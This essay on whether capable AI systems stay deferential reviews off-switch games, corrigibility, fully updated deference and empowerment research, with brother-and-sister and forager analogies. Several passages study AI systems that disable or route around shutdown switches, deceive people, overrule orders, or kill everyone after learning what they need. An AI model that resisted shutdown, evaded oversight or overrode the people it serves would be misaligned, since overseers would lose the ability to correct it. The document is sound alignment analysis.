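In the last memoir, which is the hardest case for deference, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that they would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want in such matters, since an ant that understood them would no longer be much like an ant. He thinks that if the Council gave up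 and maximized the ants' pleasure minus their pain, its decision would reflect its own view of what is good for ants more than anything ants want. A benefactor that relies on extrapolated volition can therefore end up benefiting others by its own standards without ever deciding to stop deferring to them.

How much this matters depends on how much more the benefactor understands than those it helps. Conitzer says that many alignment researchers may have a more modest AI in mind, one whose reasons people could follow with enough help. He suspects that some important things lie beyond human understanding, citing how little intuitive grasp of quantum physics anyone has gained in a century. The Council could also have left the ants on the ground. Ants have no view about relativistic travel, so a deferential benefactor has no reason to provide it. It does have a reason to protect them from the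 fungus, because ants struggle to stay alive even though they have no concept of infection.

### One standard and all standards

A pointer can be shorter than any particular rich standard and still be much less likely to arise at random than own-standard benevolence as a whole. Suppose a process writes goals as random strings of bits, and the first five bits give the form of the goal. One of the 32 possible forms is a list of twenty weights, and another is a pointer to one person's values.

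| Goal | Chance of getting it |
|---|---|
| One particular list of weights | 1 in 2²⁰⁵ (about 5 × 10⁶¹) |
| The pointer to the sister's values, correctly interpreted | 1 in 2⁹⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁹) |
| Some list of weights or other | 1 in 32 |

Correctly deferring to someone's values is simpler than benefiting them by any one rich standard, and so vastly more likely. But there are so many possible standards that benefiting them by some standard or other is vastly more likely than correct deference.

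But the last row includes every list, even those that would make the sister miserable. "Some pointer or other" also has a chance of 1 in 32, and most pointers would be just as bad for her, since they point at a stranger or are wrong about what she wants. To find out which form is safer for her, we would have to compare the share of lists that are tolerable to her with the share of pointers that are.

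Neither share has to be tiny. Suppose she would accept any list in which each of the 20 weights falls in the right quarter of its range. Then she would accept one list in 4²⁰, or about one in a trillion. If only five of the weights had to be that accurate, she would accept one in 1,024.

Pointing at someone's values can also tolerate errors. The supplement's seven readings of "free people getting what they want" suggest roughly seven decisions that an AI would have to make, such as whether to grant one person's wish if it would destroy everyone else. If each decision has one good and one bad answer, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and only one has a good answer to every question.

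| What people could live with | Acceptable combinations | Share of the 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers to all seven questions | 1 | 0.8% |
| Good answers to four particular questions, and any answers to the other three | 8 | 6% |
| Good answers to any five or more | 29 | 23% |
| Good answers to any four or more | 64 | 50% |

These shares are the AI's chances of success only if it answers at random. If it had a 90% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it would get all seven right 48% of the time and at least five right 97% of the time. An AI that understood one question well would probably understand the others too, so its chance of getting all seven right would be higher than 48%.

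Some mistakes are much worse than others, though. If a bad answer to the question about wishes for everyone's destruction is fatal, the AI has to get that question right and at least four of the other six. If it has a 90% chance of getting each question right, its chance of success falls from 97% to 89%, and most of the remaining risk comes from the fatal question. We therefore can't infer much about how narrow the target is from the number of possible readings. The AI's chance of getting the few critical decisions right matters more, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

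### Keeping options open

A benefactor might avoid many of these decisions by aiming at something simpler that usually goes along with a person getting what they want. Researchers have studied one such goal, called empowerment, which means giving the person as much influence as possible over what happens next. A brother with this goal would give his sister the $1,200 in cash, without having to learn that she prefers riding.

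Empowerment is measured in bits. If the sister can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes, she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of it, and if nothing she does makes any difference, she has none. More generally, it measures how much information her actions provide about the states that follow. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a version of this measure as the goal of an assistant, which tries to strengthen the link between a person's actions and later states. The paper's theoretical analysis connects this goal to the rewards the person could earn across many possible tasks.

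*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. The model learns to write only the predictable part, defined as the longest continuation whose total probability, as estimated by a language model, stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is one half and the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The running product is 0.77 after three words and 0.23 after four, so the assistant writes three words and leaves the fourth to the programmer. The programmer skips the routine typing and keeps the design decisions, and the assistant does not need to infer what the program is for.

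This kind of help can leave other people worse off. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated grids in which a user and a bystander each try to reach targets while an assistant moves boxes to help the user. They compared the bystander's influence over later states with the influence the bystander would have had under a reference assistant, such as one that moves at random. Depending on the conditions, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grids.

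The rate varied dramatically with the assistant's objective even when the layouts stayed the same, so crowded grids don't fully explain it. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Unlike real bystanders, the simulated ones couldn't adapt to the assistant or complain about it. An assistant with a pointer to the user's wants might have done similar damage, since a user who wants to reach a target may not care who is stuck behind a box. The experiment is mainly evidence that a benefactor needs to take everyone it affects into account, whatever its goal.

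Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of power that covers whole populations. For each person, they take the probability of achieving each possible goal, discounted for delay, then square these probabilities, add them up and take the base-2 logarithm. Someone who could achieve any of eight goals for certain has 3 bits of power, while someone with an even chance at each has log₂(8 × ¼) = 1 bit. The total across people gives extra weight to those with the least power. At one setting of the formula, if four people have one bit each, no gain to three of them could make up for taking away the fourth person's only bit.

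The proposal is purely theoretical so far, but it predicts some behavior that looks a lot like deference. The AI would offer a manageable number of options, make binding promises so that people could plan around it, and ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. For example, if people gave the wrong order 10% of the time and didn't mind waiting much, it would wait to hear the order twice before acting.

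This measure still requires an understanding of people. The AI needs a model of how people would behave for each goal they might have, although it never has to know what anyone actually wants. Someone also has to decide which possible goals to include and who counts as human. The formulas contain seven adjustable numbers, which at ten bits each would take 70 bits, more than twice the 30 bits assigned to "what counts as her values" in the earlier comparison.

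An AI that maximizes people's power is also applying its own standard, which sometimes conflicts with what people want. Heitzig and Potham expect it to withhold things that people might use to harm themselves, unless it thought they most probably wouldn't. It might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if accurate beliefs would leave everyone less able to achieve their goals. It would usually let people pause it, but it would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because they would permanently lose the power its help gives them. A deferential AI would leave the button working if people wanted to manage without that help.

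## Does deference weaken as the benefactor becomes more capable?

A deferential AI that leaves its off button working may still think that people are making a mistake when they try to press it. The AI will be right about this more often as the capability gap (the difference in knowledge and power between benefactor and beneficiary) grows.

Suppose a brother becomes far cleverer and richer than his sister. He gets better at working out what she wants, so he is less likely to project his own tastes onto her. But he also thinks of better alternatives to her plans and grows surer of his judgment, which makes overruling her look more attractive. She also loses the power to stop him, because he no longer needs her help or fears her anger.

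A beneficiary's loss of the power to object matters most when the benefactor was never deferential. Suppose a brother would gain 5 from overruling his sister about the motorcycle, because he thinks it would be good for her, but would lose 8 from the quarrel afterwards. He lets her ride. Once he is so powerful that he would lose only 1 from the quarrel, he overrules her. He looks less deferential than before, but his attitude toward her is the same, since he had let her ride only to avoid the quarrel. A purely deferential brother gains nothing by overruling her, so he would let her ride even without the threat of a quarrel.

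Better knowledge of his sister helps a deferential brother choose what she would choose, but it also gives him less reason to ask her.

### When it pays to ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses a simple model of this choice. A robot considering an action can act at once without human oversight, announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off, which has a value of zero. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best by the human's own preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

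Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the human, and the robot is 60% confident that it is good. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the human never makes mistakes, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 9.8 and asking 9.9, so the advantage of asking shrinks from 4 to 0.1.

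Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The result depends on her decision carrying information about whether the action is good. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would have no reason to keep it working.

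Real people make mistakes. Let p be the robot's confidence that the action is good, and e the chance that the human decides wrongly. Then

acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p)

asking is worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves 10(1 − p − e). So the robot prefers asking to acting only while its own chance of being wrong, 1 − p, is greater than hers, e.

| Robot's confidence | Acting | Asking someone who never errs | Asking someone who errs 5% of the time |
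|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

If the human errs 5% of the time, the robot acts without asking her once it is more than 95% confident that the action is good. When it is more than 95% confident that the action is bad, it switches itself off without asking, since she might wrongly tell it to go ahead.

As the robot learns, its own chance of error falls, but the human's may rise because a more capable robot proposes things that she finds harder to judge. If her judgment is no better than a coin toss, the robot has no reason to ask her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

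When the stakes are higher, the robot must be more confident before it stops asking. If the bad outcome is −100 instead of −10, then at 99% confidence acting is worth 8.9 and asking about 9.4, and the robot keeps asking until it is about 99.5% confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used a model of human error in which people mostly make mistakes about unimportant things. Under their formula, someone who errs 5% of the time when 10 units are at stake errs 36% of the time over 2 units and only 0.3% of the time over 20. That seems reasonable for choices people understand, but someone who doesn't understand a proposal may not notice that it is a disaster, however large.

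Designers might try to keep the robot permanently unsure of its judgments. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with too little confidence in its judgments is less useful, and that its usefulness falls more steeply when it has more actions to choose from.

Later work specifies more exactly when a robot will let people switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human signals her preferences and the robot estimates them from the signal. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences, though uncertainty may not be enough. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons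 why it may not be enough. An AI might not value learning, and one that does might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

### Following orders and serving wants

A single decision about an off switch is weak evidence of what happens over a long acquaintance. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that receives a series of orders from a human who sometimes orders the wrong thing. The ten actions possible at each step differed in ten features that the human might care about. The robot used her orders to estimate how much she cared about each feature, then took the action that looked best by that estimate, whether or not she had ordered it.

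The robot served the human better than one that always obeyed, and it grew less obedient as it learned. Eventually it obeyed her only when her order was the best she could have given. Milli and colleagues also proved that, for a robot with a correct model, complete obedience is the best policy only if the human is perfectly rational. The more mistakes she makes, the more she eventually gains from being disobeyed, although the robot takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are less informative.

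This is a decline in obedience, but not in deferential kindness as the formula U = c + a·V defines it, because the robot's aim never changes. If the sister asks for the road to the coast but reads the map upside down, a brother who ignores her directions and drives her to the coast is still giving her what she wants, though she has less say in the decision. As long as he understands her wants accurately, she loses little that she cares about, unless she cares about deciding for herself.

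If the picture is inaccurate, her orders were her way of correcting it. Suppose the brother thinks she cares only about price and safety in a motorcycle. She orders one that is more expensive and more dangerous than another in the shop, because it is beautiful. No mixture of concern for price and safety could explain her order, so he puts it down to confusion and buys the other one. Milli and colleagues found more generally that a robot is less obedient than it should be if its model leaves out something the human cares about, and more obedient if its model includes irrelevant features.

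They therefore recommend giving robots a more complex model of human preferences than seems necessary. They also found that a robot is most likely to follow a person's first order if it learns by picking the preferences that best explain her orders so far, compared with the other methods they considered. If a robot that learns this way still ignores the first order, its model is probably missing something, and it can respond by becoming more obedient. So pointing a robot to someone's values is less safe when the description of what she might want is too short, and it is worth using some of the bits saved by the pointer to make that description longer.

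### Mistakes that more evidence does not correct

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that the off-switch result fails just when people most need the switch. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the game, in which a human and a robot share the human's goal but only the human knows what it is.)

In Carey's example, an AI chooses between a safe path that is worth 1 to the human and a risky path that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what she wants. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error that leads the AI to value the −50 outcome at +54. A faulty AI rates the risky path above the safe one whatever she wants, so nothing she orders can change its choice. In 5% of cases she therefore gets −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, since no outcome is worth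 more than 2.

An off switch doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it, because a faulty AI still expects good results from continuing. Programmers could instead build in a rule that the AI must shut down when told to. The human can then order the safe path and press the switch if the AI takes the risky one, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the AI can find a route on which the switch doesn't work, the faulty version takes it. Programmers could also promise the AI a large reward for shutting down, but then the working version shuts down too and nobody gets anything.

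A person can make a similar mistake. Suppose the brother believes that his sister refuses help out of politeness, and that she would refuse 95% of the time if she wanted the help and 90% of the time if she didn't. Every refusal then makes him slightly more confident that she wants it, even though he is listening carefully and reasoning correctly. If he starts out 50% sure, twenty refusals leave him about 75% sure.

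A benefactor can keep learning and still not converge on what the beneficiary wants. Its factual errors will tend to disappear as it becomes more capable, but an error in its rule for interpreting people may not, because it uses that rule to interpret any evidence that the rule is wrong. Carey concluded that it would be safer to rely on one small, carefully checked shutdown mechanism than on getting the AI's whole picture of human values right. There would be less to get right, though the mechanism would have to withstand an AI that may look for ways around it.

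### Learning everything and then acting alone

Yudkowsky raises a related objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. When people try to shut it down, they point out that they know what that color is and it doesn't yet. Because the AI needs people only for this information, it asks them, learns that the color is red, and then kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

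The objection also applies to much kinder benefactors. Suppose the brother holds the $1,200 in trust and his sister asks him to hand it over. He isn't sure whether she would rather ride or sail. He thinks she will get 50% of the satisfaction the money could buy if he guesses now, and 90% if she spends it herself, because she is bad at spotting bargains. If those were his only options, he would give her the money. But he could also keep it for a month, ask her a lot of questions and then do the shopping, which he thinks would bring her 98%. So he refuses to hand it over, since his uncertainty gives him a reason to question her but no reason to give up control.

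Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted this limit. In their game, the robot can learn more only from the human's decision about the switch. They wrote that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide whether to act.

The sister may benefit greatly from the arrangement if her brother has understood her. If she would hate having him run her affairs, an accurate picture of her wants includes that, and keeping the money would no longer score 98%. The objection is therefore most serious when combined with Carey's, because a brother who has misunderstood her but expects to understand her completely in a month has no reason to let her stop him now.

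In replies printed in the essay, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, said the paperclip AI could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers had it start by assigning the truth zero probability. An AI that starts with broad uncertainty, he said, will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. If its final idea of human values were slightly off, so that people got 99.9% of what they could have had, he thought they would probably still be far better off than they could manage alone.

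Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. The AI can also predict this and protect itself in advance. He thinks any rule that people currently know how to state for learning human preferences would settle on something far from what they want. Even with a perfect rule, he thinks, people would be unable to switch the AI off, though they would not need to.

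Russell's figure of 99.9% measures the error by its results, so he is assuming that a small mistake in the AI's values has small effects. That is often false. The brother left only riding out of his picture of his sister's good, yet his gift was worth nothing to her. But an AI using almost any rule for interpreting people would conclude that they don't want to be killed.

Defenders of the approach also point out that an AI with a long future has little reason to hurry. One that expected to run for a billion years could spend a thousand of them studying people and use only a millionth of its time. Patience would help with mistakes that come from haste, but not with the brother who thinks his sister is being polite, since another thousand years of refusals would only convince him further. The essay's central question is whether an AI could end up with a wrong idea of human preferences that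 nobody could correct, and it seems clear that some designs could.

### Deferring because the decision is hers

All of these arguments concern a benefactor who defers because of what the other person knows. Groll describes a patient, Bob, who refused a feeding tube and wanted his doctor to defer because the decision was his, however sure she was that he was wrong.

An agent that defers for Bob's reason asks at 60% confidence and still asks at 99.99%, because the decision remains the patient's however much the agent learns about what he wants. In the off-switch game, this policy loses 10(p + e − 1) in expected value whenever the robot would otherwise have acted, which is never more than 0.5 with a human who errs 5% of the time. But the loss grows with what the benefactor can offer. If the action is worth +1,000 or −1,000, always asking can lose up to 50. A benefactor that treated the person's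 say as one good among others would at some point decide that the loss was too large. One that accepts the person's authority doesn't weigh the loss against the person's say, although it would gain more by doing so as the stakes rise.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI assistants, holding that "a mandate is not only an inferred preference". An assistant may be nearly certain that its user would like a later flight, but that certainty doesn't authorize it to change the booking.

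Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown, and some have looked for a basis for corrigibility that would not weaken as the AI learns. *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an AI that allows for the possibility that its whole formula for learning from its programmers is wrong. This doubt is closer to humility than to an ordinary uncertainty that the AI could average over and resolve. It would lead the AI to let the programmers watch and correct it even when its own formula told it to ignore them. Nobody has yet turned this idea into working mathematics. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. It points out that the off-switch result requires an AI that is already trying to serve a human's utility function, which is itself a hard problem.

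It is odd to ask a very powerful agent to be corrigible, since it would be accepting limits it could overcome. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), this seems to require that the agent really values accepting the limits, that its construction makes evasion impossible, or that it isn't so capable after all. The paper leaves open another possibility, that a capable agent would work out that keeping people's trust is worthwhile. But that reason would last only while the agent needed their trust, and a large enough capability gap would remove the need.

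Respect for authority can also weaken as the gap in capability grows, for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. Most people think that authority over one's own life requires some competence, which is why Groll's confused patient Carl doesn't have the final say. If the standard of competence is fixed, such as being able to understand the decision and its main consequences, Bob still meets it when his doctor becomes a thousand times cleverer. But if people lose their say once someone else is vastly better at deciding, every adult eventually loses it. A benefactor that respects authority therefore needs the fixed standard, and it also has to resist concluding that nobody really understands anything.

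Some proposals might be beyond human understanding. Bob can't give informed consent to a treatment that no one could explain to him, but he can still refuse it. A benefactor that respects his authority would have to forgo such treatments or find a version he could understand.

This kind of deference is more durable than the kind based on uncertainty, but it takes more to specify. A benefactor whose goal points to what the sister wants will do some asking without a separate instruction, as long as there is something to learn. Respecting her authority also requires specifying which decisions are hers, which belong to other people, and what counts as her having made one. These specifications add to the goal's description length, and they are the part of the goal that a very capable benefactor will be most tempted to get around.

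### Motives that only power tells apart

A person's different reasons for being nice may be impossible to tell apart until that person deals with someone much weaker. The commenter on Sotala's hypothesis who worried about a powerful AI changing what people want thought that niceness comes naturally among agents of similar strength because so many different values lead to the same behavior. The four brothers in the table all give the sister eight riding days and four deposits while they have only $1,200 to work with.

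| What the brother is after | What he does if he can reshape her tastes |
|---|---|
| Satisfying whatever she wants at the time | Gives her a passion for something free, such as looking out of the window |
| Satisfying for good what she wants today | Makes sure she never tires of motorcycles |
| Satisfying her wants, including her wishes about how they change | Leaves her tastes alone unless she would welcome the change |
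| Seeing her save, without a quarrel | Makes her love saving |

Only the brother in the third row is deferential in a way she would recognize. She could not learn which of the four she had by watching him for years. Promoting him gradually would not help either if he gained the power to change her tastes all at once.

As a benefactor grows stronger, many goals that aren't truly deferential stop producing deferential behavior, while the number of truly deferential goals stays the same. This is probably the best argument that deferential kindness becomes a smaller target.

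Sotala thought the outcome depended on the details. He suggested imagining the kindest and wisest person you know as a superintelligence, with any evolved urge to exploit power removed and a permanent love of everyone added. He found it at least plausible that this person would stay truly nice. I agree, and the example shows that power need not destroy the right motive. But it assumes someone who already has that motive, and weak agents with other motives look just like that person.

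### Advisers, parents and pets

People have some experience of capability gaps, though none as large as the one between humans and a superintelligent AI. That experience may still indicate which of the three effects matter most.

Power might keep people from using their understanding of others. The psychologist Adam Galinsky and his colleagues have argued that it makes people worse at taking another person's point of view, though other researchers have struggled to replicate some of the evidence. If the claim is right, a person who becomes more capable than others finds them easier to understand but is less inclined to try. It would be risky to expect the same of an AI, which may model people routinely and has no human habits of attention to lose.

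Experts who disregard other people's advice are often behaving reasonably. Suppose the brother's estimates of what a used motorcycle will sell for are typically off by $100, and his sister's by $300. If their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives her estimate a weight of 10%, because the weights depend on the squares of the errors. If he improves until he is typically off by $30, the weight on her estimate falls to about 1%. He should discount her estimates more as the gap in accuracy grows, just as the robot in the off-switch game should ask less.

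Her opinion of the price is separate from her wish to own the motorcycle. Knowing about engines doesn't help him judge whether the wind in her hair is worth the risk to her, and if he knows her only moderately well, her own view is still the best evidence on that. An expert who gets used to discounting other people's views of the facts may start to discount their views of what is worth having. This seems a real danger for AI, because a system that is nearly always right about the facts will get little practice in deferring.

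Most parents defer more as their children grow and the gap in ability between them narrows. The rule from the off-switch game predicts this even if the parents' love for the child stays the same. A mother who is 85% sure that it is too cold to go without a coat has no reason to consult a child who is wrong about such things 40% of the time, but she should consult one who is wrong 10% of the time. Children also become better able to resist, leave home and claim the rights of adults, so it is hard to tell whether their better judgment or their greater power makes parents give way. Nearly all parents also expect the gap to close, whereas a benefactor that expects it to widen has no future adult to prepare for.

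Pets are at the other extreme. Many people love their dogs and still have them vaccinated and neutered despite their obvious objections, but let them choose which cushion to sleep on. This fits the view that deference comes from uncertainty, since a dog knows better than its owner which cushion is comfortable but doesn't know about rabies. It also suggests that affection alone won't keep a much more capable benefactor deferential, because owners love their dogs without deferring to them on most things. But unlike dogs, which can't understand why they are vaccinated, people can understand a great deal if someone takes the trouble to explain it. Farm animals are weaker evidence about how a gap in capability affects kindness, since what their owners want from them conflicts with what the animals want.

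An aging parent is a closer parallel than either, because the parent once had full authority and the gap in ability is widening. Suppose a daughter handles money better than her eighty-year-old father, and the difference grows every year. If she deferred to him only because he might know better, she would take over his accounts as soon as she became more reliable than he was. Many adult children wait much longer, until the parent can no longer follow the decisions, and the law in many countries presumes that adults can decide for themselves until someone shows otherwise. So some people keep treating a decision as another person's after they have become better at making it. But relatives and courts are watching them, and the parent used to make decisions for them.

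## Where human respect for other people's choices came from

Relatives and courts give the daughter a reason to leave her father's accounts alone, whatever she feels about him. Our ancestors may have had a similar reason to respect one another's choices long before anyone valued doing so, because they had more to lose than to gain from fighting over those choices.

### Keeping what you hold

The biologist John Maynard Smith and his colleagues used a model called the hawk-dove game to explain why animals often settle disputes without a serious fight. Suppose two animals compete for a prize worth 4 units to either, and losing a fight does 10 units of harm. A hawk always fights. A dove makes threats but retreats if the other animal fights. Two hawks are equally likely to win, so each gets (4 − 10)/2 = −3 on average. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, and two doves get 2 each on average.

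A population of only doves can't last, because a single hawk would get 4 every time and leave more offspring. A population of only hawks can't last either, because a single dove would always retreat and get 0, which is better than the −3 hawks get from each other. The two types do equally well when 40% of the animals are hawks, since doves then average 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and hawks average 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

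Animals do better if they all follow the rule "keep what you hold, yield what others hold". Each fights if it reached the prize first and retreats if the other did. If each gets there first half the time, everyone averages 2 and nobody fights. An animal that breaks the rule while all the others follow it does worse:

| What the animal does | When it holds the prize | When the other holds it | Average |
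|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always fights | 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Never fights | 2 | 0 | 1 |

So respect for possession can last in a population where nobody cares about others. The opposite rule, "give up what you hold and take what others hold", would also prevent every fight and earn 2 on average. The arithmetic explains why animals might settle on a shared rule, but not why the rule favors the holder. Perhaps holders usually value the prize more, or know better how to use it.

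Other behavior can look like this kind of respect. The biologist Nick Davies found that when two male speckled wood butterflies met in a patch of sunlight, the one already there always won. The intruder seemed to be following the rule of yielding to the resident, but later researchers suggested that the sun had warmed the resident and made him the better fighter.

A person's decisions about their own life are a little like possessions. Whether to ride a motorcycle is a sister's decision, just as her brother's job is his. If each expects the other to defend such decisions fiercely, they can avoid many quarrels by not interfering. But a rule against interfering doesn't require anyone to help. A brother who followed it would let his sister buy a motorcycle, but it would give him no reason to drive her to the dealer.

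The rule also depends on the two sides being fairly evenly matched. Suppose the animal without the prize is stronger and wins a fight with probability q. If the holder always defends the prize, attacking is worth

4q − 10(1 − q) = 14q − 10

and yielding is worth 0. Attacking therefore pays once q is above 10/14, or about 71%. At 60% it loses 1.6 on average, while at 80% it gains 1.2.

The weaker side may lose the prize well before that. A holder with a 20% chance of winning would average −7.2 by fighting, so it does better to hand over the prize if it expects an attack. Even an equally matched holder would do better to give up if it were sure the other side would attack. The rule works below 71% only because intruders expect holders to fight. When the stronger side's chance of winning is above 71%, it does better to attack even if the holder is certain to fight.

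People differ in strength too, so something else must have kept strong people from taking over weaker people's decisions. Feelings may have been part of it. Curry (2004), in *Morality as Natural History*, argues from game theory and animal behavior that David Hume was right to trace moral values to passions in human nature that aim at the common good. But evolution would have had to favor those passions even in people who could have gained by ignoring them.

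### Partners who can leave

Humans may have come to respect other people's choices because bullies lost their friends. Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber develop a theory of this kind in *A mutualistic approach to morality* (2013). People can often choose whom to cooperate with. If two people hunt together and one keeps most of the meat, the other can look for a fairer partner. Someone who gives away too much also does badly, because others take advantage. Over many generations, this competition for partners would favor people who share fairly and, according to the theory, who care about fairness for its own sake.

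When players in the hawk-dove game can choose their partners, an attacker can lose the benefits of future meetings with his victim. Suppose a strong man is certain to win a prize worth 4 if he attacks. If his victim would have brought him 0.5 in each of their next ten meetings but now avoids him, he loses 5. He does better by holding back, even though he would win every fight.

Partner choice can also reward active help on the other person's terms. The brother spent $1,200 on four riding days and eight deposits, chosen by his own standards, but the gift pleased his sister only as much as $952 in cash would have. If he kept choosing this way, he would have to spend about $1,510 to please her as much as a friend who spent $1,200 on what she wanted. If she can choose between them, she has a good reason to prefer the friend, which gives her brother a good reason to find out what she likes.

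The theory's evidence comes largely from experiments in which people divide money. Participants often split a windfall evenly, but when somebody has earned the money, they tend to consider who contributed what. One would expect this if people judged an offer by what a fair partner would accept. The results are weaker evidence about evolution, since people could also learn such judgments from their culture. The step from fairness to deference is plausible, but these experiments, which are about fair shares, did not test it.

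Partner choice also rewards pleasing people, which isn't quite the same as caring whether they get what they want. A flatterer, for example, can be a popular companion. Partner choice protects only people who have something to offer and somewhere else to go, so a servant who can't leave has to put up with a master who thinks he knows best.

### Coalitions against bullies

Weaker people can also gang up. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that nomadic hunter-gatherers live as equals even though most people want to dominate others if they can. He thought most people also resent being dominated, and will settle for equality if the alternative is someone else being in charge. The members of a band therefore watch for anyone who starts giving orders. They gossip about him, make fun of him and ignore what he says. If that fails, they may move away from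 him or, in extreme cases, kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the group dominates its would-be leaders.

A coalition lowers the strong man's chance of winning. If he gains 4 by winning and loses 10 by losing, attacking someone he beats 80% of the time is worth 1.2 to him on average. If two others join the defender and the strong man's chance falls to 40%, attacking is worth −4.4. Weapons also help the defender, since a spear lets a weak person injure a strong one. If the strong man lost 100 in a defeat instead of 10, he would need to win about 96% of the time before attacking was worthwhile.

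Boehm based his account on anthropologists' descriptions of many small societies. Richard Lee reported that the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari insult the meat a successful hunter brings home so that he won't start to think of himself as a chief. Boehm also compared humans with chimpanzees and other apes to work out what our common ancestors were probably like. Both kinds of evidence are indirect. Recent foragers don't live exactly as our ancestors did, and some foraging societies, such as those of the Pacific Northwest Coast, had nobles and slaves. But Boehm's evidence establishes that people without police or courts can keep strong individuals in check, and that many have made an effort to do so.

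This explains non-interference well, but it explains much less about help. A coalition that stops a man from ordering his neighbors about doesn't make him curious about what they would like. The coalition can also overrule people itself. A band that mocks a proud hunter is meddling in how he feels about his own success, and it may overrule a man who would rather keep his meat.

### Foragers who give no orders

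In some foraging societies, respect for other people's choices goes further than a ban on bullying. The anthropologist Peter Gardner lived among the Paliyans, a foraging people of southern India, and reported that adults avoid competing with one another, try not to show anyone disrespect and often deal with conflict by walking away. In *Foragers' Pursuit of Individual Autonomy* (1991), he compared the Paliyans with other foragers and considered explanations for why so many of them prize independence.

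Later fieldwork in the forests of the Congo Basin found similar habits. Barry Hewlett and others who worked with the Aka and neighboring groups reported that adults rarely give one another orders or stop small children from doing what they want, even when a child picks up a sharp knife. Adam Boyette and Sheina Lew-Levy watched BaYaka adults give children tasks and found that the children were free to refuse.

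Parents who let a toddler keep a knife go well beyond what the hawk-dove game requires, because they would win any fight over it. So either these parents have internalized respect for autonomy or they think that children learn best this way. If the second explanation is right, they would still be benefiting the child by their own standard, though an unusual one. We can't tell which explanation is right from how rarely they interfere.

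The descriptions also don't explain how the respect arose. One simple explanation is that foragers can leave. An adult who can find food almost anywhere doesn't need to stay with a domineering relative, who may soon be left alone. Another is that some foragers, including the Paliyans, have long lived near stronger farming peoples and may have learned to avoid conflict. These explanations fit some groups better than others, and neither explains why people would help a neighbor who has made his own choices.

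Foragers help one another a great deal, often on the recipient's terms. The anthropologist Nicolas Peterson described a practice he called demand sharing, in which people give because someone asks. The person in need decides when to ask and what to ask for, so the giver doesn't have to guess. This is the closest thing in the anthropological record to an institution of deferential help. But the giver is often under heavy pressure. People hide tobacco and food to avoid requests, which they would be unlikely to do if their only motive were to give their neighbors what those neighbors wanted.

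### A fluke or a common outcome?

Partner choice, coalitions and the freedom to leave could all have arisen in other social species, but Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that they would have been enough to make those species kind. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares mentions as evidence for the other side that ruthlessness hasn't spread through the whole human population and that people are fairly good at noticing who only pretends to care about them. But he thinks kindness is just one way to win allies. A creature could also build a long record of honesty, have a mind that others can easily inspect, or even merge with its allies into a single agent.

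He argues that even if a species did solve the problem by adopting some of its partners' goals, many details could vary: how much of a partner's goals it adopts, how long its patience lasts, which kinds of cheating it notices, and what turns tolerance into friendship. Humans have one particular combination of these traits, and creatures with a different one might be kind in ways that we would not recognize as kindness.

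Yudkowsky and Soares describe some of the human peculiarities in *Human Values Are Contingent*, another online supplement to their book. Our ancestors had to predict what friends and enemies would do without a theory of the brain, so they used their own brains as a template. This imitation affects our own feelings, so we wince when somebody else drops a rock on their toe. An AI can't take this shortcut at the start of training, because it has no body or brain like ours.

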